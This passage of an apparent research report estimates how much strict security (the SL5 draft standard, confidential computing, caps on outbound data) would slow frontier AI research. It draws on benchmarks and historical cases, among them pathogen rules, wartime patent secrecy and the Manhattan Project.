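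Neither RAND study estimates how much less a researcher would achieve in a year. The studies support a ranking of the levels and a rough threshold, with small losses up to ISL2 and large ones from ISL4, but a loss of 10% or 50% would fit that description. The workshop was also better suited to judging attacks than lost research time. Participants rated attacks and defenses, but the study reports no ratings of working hours lost. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the people who would work under these rules had little input on how much research time they would lose.

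### Preparing for SL5

In 2025 a group of engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that aims to make it possible for American AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical track has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on measures that can't be put in place in six months and that companies must start work on years earlier.

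Special chips, for example, need security features in the design before manufacturing starts, so a company that asks for them after a chip goes on sale must wait for a later generation. Buildings are another example. Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements on the rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets, with shielded walls, no wireless devices and windows only where safety codes require them. Interlocking doors at every entrance stop anyone from following an authorized person in. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

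The company also needs time to find and vet these people. It would use a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances and, for the most sensitive jobs, interview the candidate and references. But a private company can't see everything a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against a leading state, or whether companies would need classified contracts or a new law. If they needed either, part of the timetable would be outside their control.

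The draft's strictest rules are meant to leave most daily work unaffected. It describes an isolated network for research, with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it for anything that touches the most sensitive models directly. Within an enclave, only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run, and nobody may program interactively. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI models can try out code without a full human review if the code runs in a confined environment. An AI system that designs its own experiments could therefore keep working at close to its usual speed, as long as they don't need the protected weights.

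Training may be harder to accommodate. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers too large for the outbound cap must travel on encrypted drives. A company that spreads one training run over several sites might have to give that up, or redesign the run so that the sites exchange updates only once a day by courier, an idea Thiergart and colleagues label speculative. Giving up multi-site training could cause more delay than any entry check, because it would limit a run to the chips at one site. Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as an open question and ask for ways around it.

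Screening incoming data could also cause delays. An enemy could hide material in a dataset to corrupt any model trained on it, so under the draft the company keeps all outside data in a separate area until it has been screened. Automatic detectors do the first check, and people review at least a sample of what the detectors flag. No detector yet works reliably against a skilled attacker, and making one strict enough to let fewer attacks through would also hold up a lot of harmless data.

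The six-month figure is a goal for a company that has already done the long preparation. It doesn't mean that training would stop for six months, and the draft doesn't estimate how much slower work would be afterwards. The draft is only version 0.1. It thanks the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic for their contributions, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

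There is little evidence about where companies stand today. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page about the project, says current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5. It also predicts that, without a change of course, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. The dates in the draft standard make a better outcome unlikely. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating its research, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. Even if every preparation finished on time, SL5 might arrive a year after the models it is meant to protect. A company would then have to pause, continue with weaker protection, or keep the new models out of its own research for a while.

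### Whether safety research would suffer more

AI researchers work in cycles: they have an idea, run an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Strict security would lengthen a cycle whenever a researcher had to wait for approval to start an experiment, install a tool or unlock a workspace that a monitoring system had frozen by mistake. If a cycle takes five working days and approvals add one more, a 24-month project would take 28.8 months. Researchers who ran several experiments at once would lose less time, because they could do other work while they waited.

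Strong protection would arguably hurt safety research more than capabilities research. Much current safety work consists of probing the most capable model available, for instance by training it in different ways to see how it responds, or by looking for holes in the systems that monitor it. The field has little general theory that would let researchers learn the same things without the model. But a company would guard its most capable model most closely, and each additional person with wide access to it adds to the risk of theft. Capabilities researchers can test at least some ideas on smaller models that need less protection.

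The draft SL5 standard gives this argument some support. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers, inside the weight enclaves. Many interpretability researchers work by changing a line of code and immediately running it again, which they couldn't do there. They might also need to send out large amounts of data about the model's internal activity, and the cap on outbound data could prevent that.

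However, training and fine-tuning also happen in the enclaves, so the teams that make models more capable would face many of the same obstacles. They would also lose time if the company restricted their use of its newest model as an assistant. Some safety research needs only a model's answers. For example, a team testing whether a monitor catches bad behavior could send its questions across the boundary and receive short replies. The argument is therefore most convincing for interpretability and for experiments that retrain the strongest model. Nobody has measured the difference in delay, and it would depend partly on whose work the company approved first.

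### How much protection is enough

The burden of security also depends on which level a company needs, and experts disagree about that. Those RAND consulted in 2024 largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and wanted only small changes to SL3, but they disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, a company can stop at SL3, where the burden is only starting to be felt, but if the second group is right, it could accept all the disruption of SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

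The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested a compromise, in which more people could use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. The experts argued just as strongly about limiting how fast data can leave. Supporters said that limits would stop theft without troubling legitimate users, while opponents said that they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues have since sided with the supporters by making a hard cap the last line of defense around the weights.

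In the work on insights, the experts' views on physical protection tended to vary with their professional backgrounds. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential against a hostile state. Former intelligence officers may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but they may also be recommending what they are used to. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because states keep their most advanced operations secret.

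In 2024, the experts' estimates of the cost of the strictest measures varied widely. By the time of the second study, those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They still disagreed about whether protecting a company's insights was worth the disruption, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each company.

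## Measured computing costs of protective technology

The RAND studies gave no figures for the burden of security, but engineers can measure one part of it, lost computing performance, by running the same AI workload on the same machine with a protection on and then off. Most of these tests are of confidential computing, which RAND's scale requires at SL4 and above.

### How confidential computing works and where it loses time

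Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before using it. Anyone who controls the machine, such as a corrupt administrator at a cloud provider, can then copy it. Confidential computing creates protected areas in the ordinary processor and the AI accelerator that even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware also issues a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the owner of the data can check before sending anything secret.

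The two areas have to exchange data through parts of the machine that an attacker may control. The processor therefore encrypts each item and leaves it in a shared staging area, where the accelerator collects and decrypts it. Computation inside the accelerator loses almost no speed, because access controls protect its memory without encrypting every byte. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's arithmetic, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on Nvidia's B300. However, the data transfer rate from the processor to the accelerator fell from 55 gigabytes a second to 11.

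Commands to the accelerator also take longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each command on the similar B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. With common serving software, one step of text generation needed about 185 commands. Protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, so output fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending the commands in one bundle.

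Protection also slows programs by making them wait for data transfers to finish, when they would normally carry on with other work. The transfers also queue behind one another.

### From the H100 to newer accelerators

Early measurements suggested that all this slowed models very little. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models on a single H100 and then on its successor, the H200, using real chat conversations of different lengths. The table converts the H100 results for one request at a time into the time a model took to write a token, a word fragment that language models read and write.

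| Model | Time per token, unprotected | Time per token, protected | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.6 ms | 8.1 ms | 6.9% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 14.3 ms | 15.0 ms | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 403 ms | 403 ms | None measurable |

Protection added between 0.5 and 0.7 milliseconds per token for both smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model does more arithmetic for each token, so a similar delay was a smaller share of its time. For the largest model, the same delay would have been under 0.2% of the time per token, too little to detect. But Zhu and colleagues had compressed that model to fit on one accelerator, and it generated only 2.5 tokens a second, much too slow for most commercial services.

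Small requests slow down more for the same reason. The wait for the first token grew by 18 to 26% for the two smaller models, because each request begins with a transfer, and the transfer delay is a larger share of the wait when there is little computing to do. Handling many requests together reduces the slowdown, since one set of commands then serves all of them.

The H200 is faster than the H100, and its losses were larger, at 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3%. Yin and Wang found the same pattern in newer chips. A workload that lost about 10% on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300. The accelerator did its work more quickly, but the time needed to move data in and out had hardly changed. In their B300 tests of models at full load, the loss ranged from 13% to 27%. At a low request rate it was only about 1%, because the machine was idle much of the time. Most of these figures come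 from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

Later tests found larger losses even on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which may explain why its size didn't reduce the loss. Newer serving software may also lose more than the 2024 version did, since it relies more on overlapping transfers with other work.

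Protection causes an especially large slowdown when a GPU switches between models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly moved models in and out of one H100's memory. Output was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced output by about a third or more. A research team that compares many versions of a model also switches often, while a commercial service may keep one model loaded for days.

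Better software removes much of the performance loss. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single B200 lost 34 to 39% of its performance with standard software, and under 1% in most tests after they rewrote how the software handled transfers. With eight B200s serving one large model, the loss was about 3%. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, which gain if customers think protection slows computing only a little. But they also published the bad results from unmodified software, which makes the good ones easier to believe.

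### Several accelerators and training

Frontier models need many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Protection encrypts this traffic too, and on the B200 it cut the speed of the links by 10 to 18%. The effect on output depends on the share of time the accelerators spend exchanging data. With eight accelerators, protection reduced output by 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and by only 1.1% for replies of 2,048 tokens, though Asad and Grunseid got about 3% when they repeated the longer test. Longer replies lose less because reading the prompt requires one large exchange, and the delay this adds is spread over more tokens.

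Training involves more of these exchanges. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that protected training on four accelerators took 8.7 times as long on average as unprotected training. For GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, it took nearly 42 times as long, which fell to three times when the researchers grouped the data into fewer, larger transfers. Nvidia had not yet released the software for protecting several accelerators together, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. These programs closely matched the real system when training language models on one accelerator, but the researchers could not check them on four.

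Asad and Grunseid later measured training on eight B200 GPUs. With the protection on, a training step took 11 to 13% longer in the usual number format and 24% longer in a more compact one. These measurements on real hardware are a much better guide to current machines than the emulated figures. If all of a developer's research computing took 13% longer while its computing supply grew fivefold a year, the delay formula would give a one-off delay of about four weeks.

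That figure could be too low for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of accelerators in many machines. An accelerator can normally send data straight to the network card, but current protection blocks that route, so the data has to go through the processor and the slow staging area. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. A new hardware standard would let the network card join the protected area, but it wasn't yet available on their machine. The overhead of protecting frontier training remains unknown until someone tests a large cluster.

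The tests also measure the computing used by today's protection, which still falls short of what SL5 would need. They leave out other security work that uses chips, such as monitoring what models do, for which OpenAI has published its own estimate.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, would delay a thief trying to copy a model's weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to transfer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that such a limit holds whatever the method of attack. It would slow a hacker and a bribed administrator equally, but it would not stop either from physically removing a drive if they had access to one.

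The wait is only useful if someone notices the theft in time. A thief could hide in normal traffic by using 1% of the allowance, but would then need more than three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut the wait from 11.6 days to 2.9, and researchers are looking for ways to make weights more compressible.

The cap also applies to legitimate traffic. The table shows how long some typical research transfers would take at one megabyte a second if nothing else used the connection. The sizes are illustrative. The second row assumes a model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token.

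| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a test of the model | 1 megabyte | 1 second |
| A record of the model's internal activity over 1,000 tokens | 3.2 gigabytes | 53 minutes |
| A billion tokens of text for training another model | 4 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| A copy of the weights for a second data center | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| A saved training run with everything needed to resume it | 7 terabytes | 81 days |

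The cap would mainly obstruct interpretability research and transfers of weights or backups between sites. Researchers could instead rebuild their tools to run inside the protected network. The developer could also grant exceptions, but someone would have to check each one, and a thief might try to exploit them.

Serving customers would also strain the allowance. At roughly four bytes a token, a machine that writes 2,500 tokens a second sends 10 kilobytes a second, so 100 machines would fill the connection. Compression could help, because text shrinks far more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a method that uses a language model to reduce chat text to roughly a twentieth of its plain size, which would let the connection carry the output of about 2,000 machines. However, the model must produce exactly the same results for the sender and the receiver, because tiny numerical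 differences between machines can make the text unreadable.

A stricter design would let the strongest model send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full reply. In tests on problems that a stronger model could solve but the weaker one had failed, ten such answers enabled the weaker model to solve 38% of basic programming problems but only 7% of competition mathematics problems. Users would lose much of the stronger model's advantage.

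Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protection intended to stop most attackers other than capable states. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and experimental. To set them, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting attacks. It expected to tighten the limits until a thief would have little chance of getting the weights out undetected, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. The company did not publish the rate it allowed or say whether the limits had slowed research. Since it was still working towards a strict limit, we can infer little from its experience in 2025 about how a limit of one megabyte a second would affect research.

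### Machine time and staff time

These tests do not include the time a researcher may spend waiting for permission to run a program. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, explain the request and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. In a hypothetical ten-hour training experiment that needs this approval, a 13% machine overhead adds 78 minutes, which more chips could offset. Waiting until the next morning for the approver's reply may add 15 hours, and more chips could not make up for that delay.

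Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some code changes, and uses Claude to help with the routine ones. It said these measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed. The claim is plausible, but it covers only the rules for changing code, and the company gave no measurements. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, so the controls may not yet have had their full effect on staff.

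The same report put 5.2% of employees in security and related roles. This share doesn't measure the slowdown, because any company of this kind needs some security staff. It also leaves out the time other employees spend on requests and reviews, and what researchers lose when they can't see a colleague's results.

The machine overhead was low partly because staff spent time reducing it. Yin and Wang tried several patches that barely helped before they found that a single scheduling setting caused more than half of the loss in their main test. Once someone publishes such a fix, other companies can copy it, so the staff time needed should fall.

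Debugging may stay slower for longer. Confidential computing deliberately disables the tools that let engineers see what an accelerator is doing at each moment, because an attacker could use that information to steal secrets. Engineers can still time a whole run, but it is harder to find out why it is slow. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% performance loss on a workload where the true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the accelerator in a bad state. They had to restart the machine before each test to get reliable figures.

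## How security rules and secrecy changed the pace of earlier research

AI companies have published little about how much research time they lose to security rules. In other fields, governments have sometimes imposed such rules, or broken off scientific contacts, suddenly enough for researchers to measure how output changed. The better studies compare the affected scientists or firms with similar ones that were barely affected, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of wars, new funding and other events of those years.

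### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, the United States tightened its rules for "select agents", the listed pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to register, limit access to people with a legitimate need, and send those people's names and fingerprints to the government for a security check. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

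In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined whether the two laws affected research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared this with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Their main measure was papers per million dollars of US research funding. The table uses their figures as given by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*.

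| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. After we divide out that increase, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much as before and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much.

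These ratios measure cost, not speed. The government was spending heavily on the field at the same time, so new researchers came in and the number of papers per year rose. Anyone counting only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where spending grows so fast that output can rise even if security measures waste much of the money.

The new funding is also the study's main weakness. Morse points out that the research may have changed, with more experiments on animals and in high-containment laboratories, both of which are expensive. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. *Klebsiella* research presumably received no comparable surge of funding, so comparing against it can't correct for all of these changes. Morse's explanations are plausible, though he had a reason to look for causes other than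 the rules, because he worked for the agency that enforces them and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version.

Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused at least part of the loss. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study of papers per dollar, told Grant in an interview for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, which included recording exact volumes whenever they moved a sample between containers. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter the most secure laboratory. By 2010 a newcomer waited six to nine months to start training in a less secure one, partly because the Army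 added its own rules.

Dias and colleagues also found that authors left select-agent research faster than they left *Klebsiella* research. Papers written jointly with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but rarer for the part of anthrax research that least needed guarding because it did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

This historical case most resembles the protection of model weights, because authorized people had to work with a dangerous object under guard. A company that vetted staff as strictly as SL5 requires would face almost the same wait for clearance. A researcher who waits six to nine months instead of one loses an extra five to eight months, or 14 to 22% of a three-year stay. At an AI company, though, she could often do useful work outside the guarded area while she waited.

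Other parts of the burden are less relevant to AI. Software can log who opened a file without paperwork, and a company can copy a dataset to an approved colleague in minutes, whereas Hensley's laboratory had been trying for nine months to get one virus sample from Germany. The fivefold rise in the cost of anthrax papers is therefore a poor guide to AI, but the later history of the rules may be more useful. The rules first applied the same controls to every listed agent, and government advisers complained that this obstructed work on the less dangerous ones. An executive order of 2010 led to stricter requirements for the 13 riskiest agents. The draft SL5 standard follows the same principle with its weight enclaves.

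### Patents that the government kept secret

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret and to withhold the patent for as long as disclosure might harm defense. An inventor who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and could not appeal. During the war the office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, about one for every 25 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

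In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied how the secrecy orders affected the firms that received them. He compared each firm's patenting in a field before and after the war, according to the share of its wartime applications in that field that the government had made secret. He estimated that a firm with every application secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50, relative to its pre-war record, than one with almost none secret. For firms without government research contracts, the fall was 40 points. Most of the effect remained in 1956–60, long after the orders had ended. Firms with contracts showed no clear change.

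Gross thinks that many firms did move their research, because small firms reacted most, whereas a switch from patents to trade secrets should have shown up mainly in large ones. Some firms may still have kept inventing without applying for patents.

He then looked at how other inventors used the secret inventions once these became public. Reviewers had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading. He relied instead on differences in the length of secrecy, which could last five years for an application from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945. For each year, he compared secret patents with open ones in the same field. Among firms without contracts, the chance that at least one later patent cited a secret one was 13 percentage points higher for applications from 1945 than for those from 1940, after adjusting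 for the change among open patents.

The difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors were about as likely to build on an idea that had been secret for a long time as on one kept secret only briefly. So the secrecy orders seem to have prevented a few years of follow-on work by outsiders, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

Gross found no loss of follow-on work for inventions by government contractors. This may be because contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. If so, secrecy does less damage when the people most able to use an idea are allowed to know about it. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, which could explain the result too, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

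The secrecy orders also delayed sales. The chemical company Du Pont's catalogs for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about a tenth of those from patents the government had never considered restricting. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The orders also kept the information secret, since new technical words from secret patents became more common in books only after the government lifted the orders.

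Gross's data leave out inventions that followed quickly, because patents did not list the earlier patents they built on until 1947. Gross also could not show that the country invented less overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing fast before the war and kept growing fast afterwards.

The effect on firms probably carries over only weakly to AI. A wartime firm often couldn't sell a secret product at all, while an AI company can train a model with a secret method and sell access to the model, so it has much less reason to leave the field. The effect on outsiders carries over better, since academics and small developers must also wait until a method leaks or someone publishes it. Their wait should be shorter than the one in Gross's data, because researchers who change jobs take ideas with them and usually don't risk prison for using what they know.

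A government could make AI methods secret by law. The US Patent Office can still order that patent applications be kept secret, though it seldom does. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

### The break in international science after 1914

The First World War split science into two camps that could hardly communicate. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organizers canceled conferences or invited only their own side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its partners. The Allies lost contact with a country whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war.

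*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares fields that had depended heavily on research from the opposing camp in the First World War with fields that had depended on it far less. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied mostly on leading research from home. The war affected both groups, but only the biochemists lost their main source of new ideas. The study measured output by counting papers in 160 top journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the output of American biochemists fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists.

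The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%, but citations to its pre-war research did not drop in the same way. If scientists had been reading the enemy's new work and refusing to cite it, they would presumably have stopped citing the old papers too. The fall therefore probably does not exaggerate how far scientists were cut off from each other's work.

Losing access to the best research did the most damage. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research suffered a decline at least twice as large as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. They also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The paper output of researchers with above-average productivity fell by 5 to 15 times as much as that of the rest. Some of that gap must be because they had more output to lose.

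The war disrupted research in many other ways, which could also explain these results. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, whom governments had recruited to develop poison gas, and when they allowed for different trends in each field within each camp. They also checked thousands of obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate. But scientists in fields that relied on German papers may also have bought German instruments or sent their students to Germany, and losing that access could account for some of the loss.

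If a 30% loss of speed applied to a whole AI project, a milestone 24 months away would take 34 months. That delay is far longer than any of the measured computing overheads would cause, but the 30% figure is probably too high for the leading companies. American biochemists before 1914 got their best ideas from elsewhere, whereas a company that makes most of its important discoveries itself is more like the American biologists, who lost little. If five equally strong companies stopped publishing, each would no longer see four-fifths of the important discoveries, which would put them closer to the biochemists' position. However, those companies hire each other's staff and can study each other's products. They can also learn what is possible from a rival's new model even when its maker explains nothing, while scientists in 1916 had no such signal from the other side of the war.

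Academics and small developers have fewer ways to find out, so the 30% figure might be a better guide for them. But many of them also lack the computing power to use a frontier method at scale, and losing access to ideas slows them less when chips are the main limit.

The finding about the top 1% probably applies to AI too. A company that publishes dozens of papers a year but holds back its two best results may look open while withholding most of what would have helped others.

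### Losing foreign collaborators and students

Tensions between the United States and China in the late 2010s strained scientific contacts between the two countries, though far less than the almost total break of 1914. From 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, investigated foreign influence in the work it funded. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2015 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere.

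Researchers with Chinese collaborators became less productive after the investigations began, and the decline was clearer when Jia and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers. The decline was strongest in fields that had received a lot of NIH money and worked closely with China. The comparison is less reliable for 2020 and 2021, because the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

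Another working paper, *Building a Wall Around Science*, covers 2016 to 2019, when ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15% less likely to enter an American PhD program. Fortune (2024) reported the paper's estimate that anti-Chinese sentiment had reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by up to 6%. Scientists in China also cited American research much less, but the South China Morning Post, citing the paper, noted that this did not appear to reduce the average number of papers they published.

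This result differs from what happened after 1914, possibly for several reasons. Chinese scientists could still download American papers even if they cited fewer, and by the late 2010s China had much strong research of its own. The average may also hide losses among the best scientists, who suffered most in the earlier case. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that less contact with American science must slow Chinese developers.

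The study can't isolate the effect of a particular security rule, since visa policy, investigations and public hostility all changed together. The 6% figure is the most useful for AI because American AI companies recruit heavily from abroad. If a quarter of a company's researchers came under suspicion and became 6% less productive, the company as a whole would lose 1.5% of its productivity, and a 24-month project would finish about 11 days late.

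If the same quarter of researchers were excluded entirely and not replaced, the project would run at 75% of its old speed and take 32 months. Such an exclusion is plausible, since a 2026 government order on access to AI models covered foreign employees. The loss of students would take longer to show. Someone who doesn't start an American PhD this year will be missing from the job market in five or six years, and by then it would be hard to trace the shortage to its cause.

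### The Manhattan Project

All four of these cases suggest that security or secrecy slows somebody down. The usual counterexample is the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and the first bomb was tested 34 months later, in July 1945. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Under his rules, most of the workers who produced uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know it was for a bomb.

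The scientists who designed the bomb worked under looser rules. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed their laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, argued that they couldn't solve the problems involved without talking to one another. The project therefore put the barriers around the whole laboratory. The site was on a remote plateau behind fences, censors read the mail, and staff needed permission to travel. Inside, scientists could discuss almost anything. New arrivals in April 1943 heard at the start of a lecture series that they were there to build a bomb. Later, a regular colloquium kept the scientific staff informed about the whole laboratory's progress. Groves disliked the colloquium but put up with it.

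The stricter rule applied to some staff even at Los Alamos. In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young Army technicians who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine problems in three months.

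That is nine times the earlier speed, but knowing the purpose can't explain the whole increase. Feynman had just taken over the group, and it had also begun to run several problems through the machines at once. He said the technicians came up with improvements themselves once they understood the work, so knowing the purpose probably contributed to that second change too. He told the story thirty years later, to an audience that enjoyed his stories, so he may have exaggerated.

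Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them this could happen. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and the Army had to let Feynman explain enough physics for the staff to make the plant safe. An accident could have delayed the project far longer than the explanation did.

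We cannot tell from this evidence how much compartmentalization delayed the project overall. The project had a huge budget and first claim on scarce materials. Groves used the money to pursue several ways of making bomb material at once, so that the failure of one would not stop the rest. No other American project had the same money and open rules, so we have no direct comparison. Gross's analysis cannot measure the delay either, because he excluded the project's patents, which had stayed secret when the government lifted the other secrecy orders.

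If secrecy had held the project to 80% of its possible speed, the work would have taken about 27 months without secrecy instead of 34, and people would still remember the actual project as astonishingly fast. The case therefore refutes the claim that a heavily guarded project must be slow, but leaves open whether the guarding caused a substantial delay.

The closest AI parallel to Los Alamos would be a government project that gathered the best researchers in one place, gave them nearly unlimited chips and let them talk freely on site. A company at ISL5 would be closer to the compartmentalization that Groves wanted and Los Alamos partly escaped. AI researchers are also harder to keep, because those who tire of the restrictions can usually find a job at a rival, whereas Los Alamos scientists had a war to win and few alternatives.

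Free discussion at Los Alamos also weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with wide access there, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The fence around the laboratory did not stop him because he worked inside it. He contributed to the spying that, by the estimate cited earlier, sped up the Soviet bomb.

### Insiders, outsiders and diverted effort

The table sets the cases side by side according to who was affected.

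| Case | People inside the restrictions | Outsiders who would have used the work | Effort that moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen rules | Much higher cost per paper, partly because of the rules | Not measured | Authors left the field faster |
| Wartime patent secrecy | No clear loss for government contractors | Less follow-on invention for a few years | Other firms, especially small ones, left the affected fields |
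| Break of 1914 | Little loss for those who relied on research from home | About 30% fewer papers | Research in the two camps grew apart |
| US–China tensions | Up to 6% lower productivity for one group | No visible loss in China, on average | Fewer Chinese students entered American PhD programs |
| Manhattan Project | Local delays, with no measure of the total | Soviet spies got around the secrecy | Many physicists left other research |

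The pathogen rules are the clearest example of a direct burden on guarded work. They governed how people handled the material every day, and rules of that kind slow the work for as long as it continues. Keeping a finished idea secret burdens its owner much less. In the patent case, secrecy acted more like a one-off delay for outsiders, and most of the gap had closed a few years after the original application.

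Access to information also matters within the guarded group. Contractors who could apply to share their inventions, and scientists who could talk freely at Los Alamos, seem to have done better than people who had to work without context. Neither comparison is clean, but both fit the workshop experts' expectation that strict internal compartments would be especially harmful to AI research. A company that can choose would probably lose less time by tightening security around the whole group than by limiting what its researchers can tell each other. It would then depend heavily on vetting, as the example of Fuchs shows.

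Wartime secrecy orders kept ideas from thousands of firms and inventors who might have used them. In AI, only a few companies have enough chips to use a frontier training method at full scale, so keeping the method from everyone else may have little effect on when the next frontier model arrives. Outsiders would benefit most from methods that make training cheaper, and secrecy could keep those methods out of their hands for as long as staff don't take them elsewhere.

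Diverted effort is the easiest effect of secrecy to overlook, because nobody records the research that a firm never started. It was also the longest-lasting effect in Gross's data. The government lifted its secrecy orders in 1945, but fifteen years later the firms most affected were still less likely to patent in the fields they had left. If security requirements pushed smaller developers out of frontier AI, relaxing the rules later might not bring them back.

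## Company reports of training and research held back

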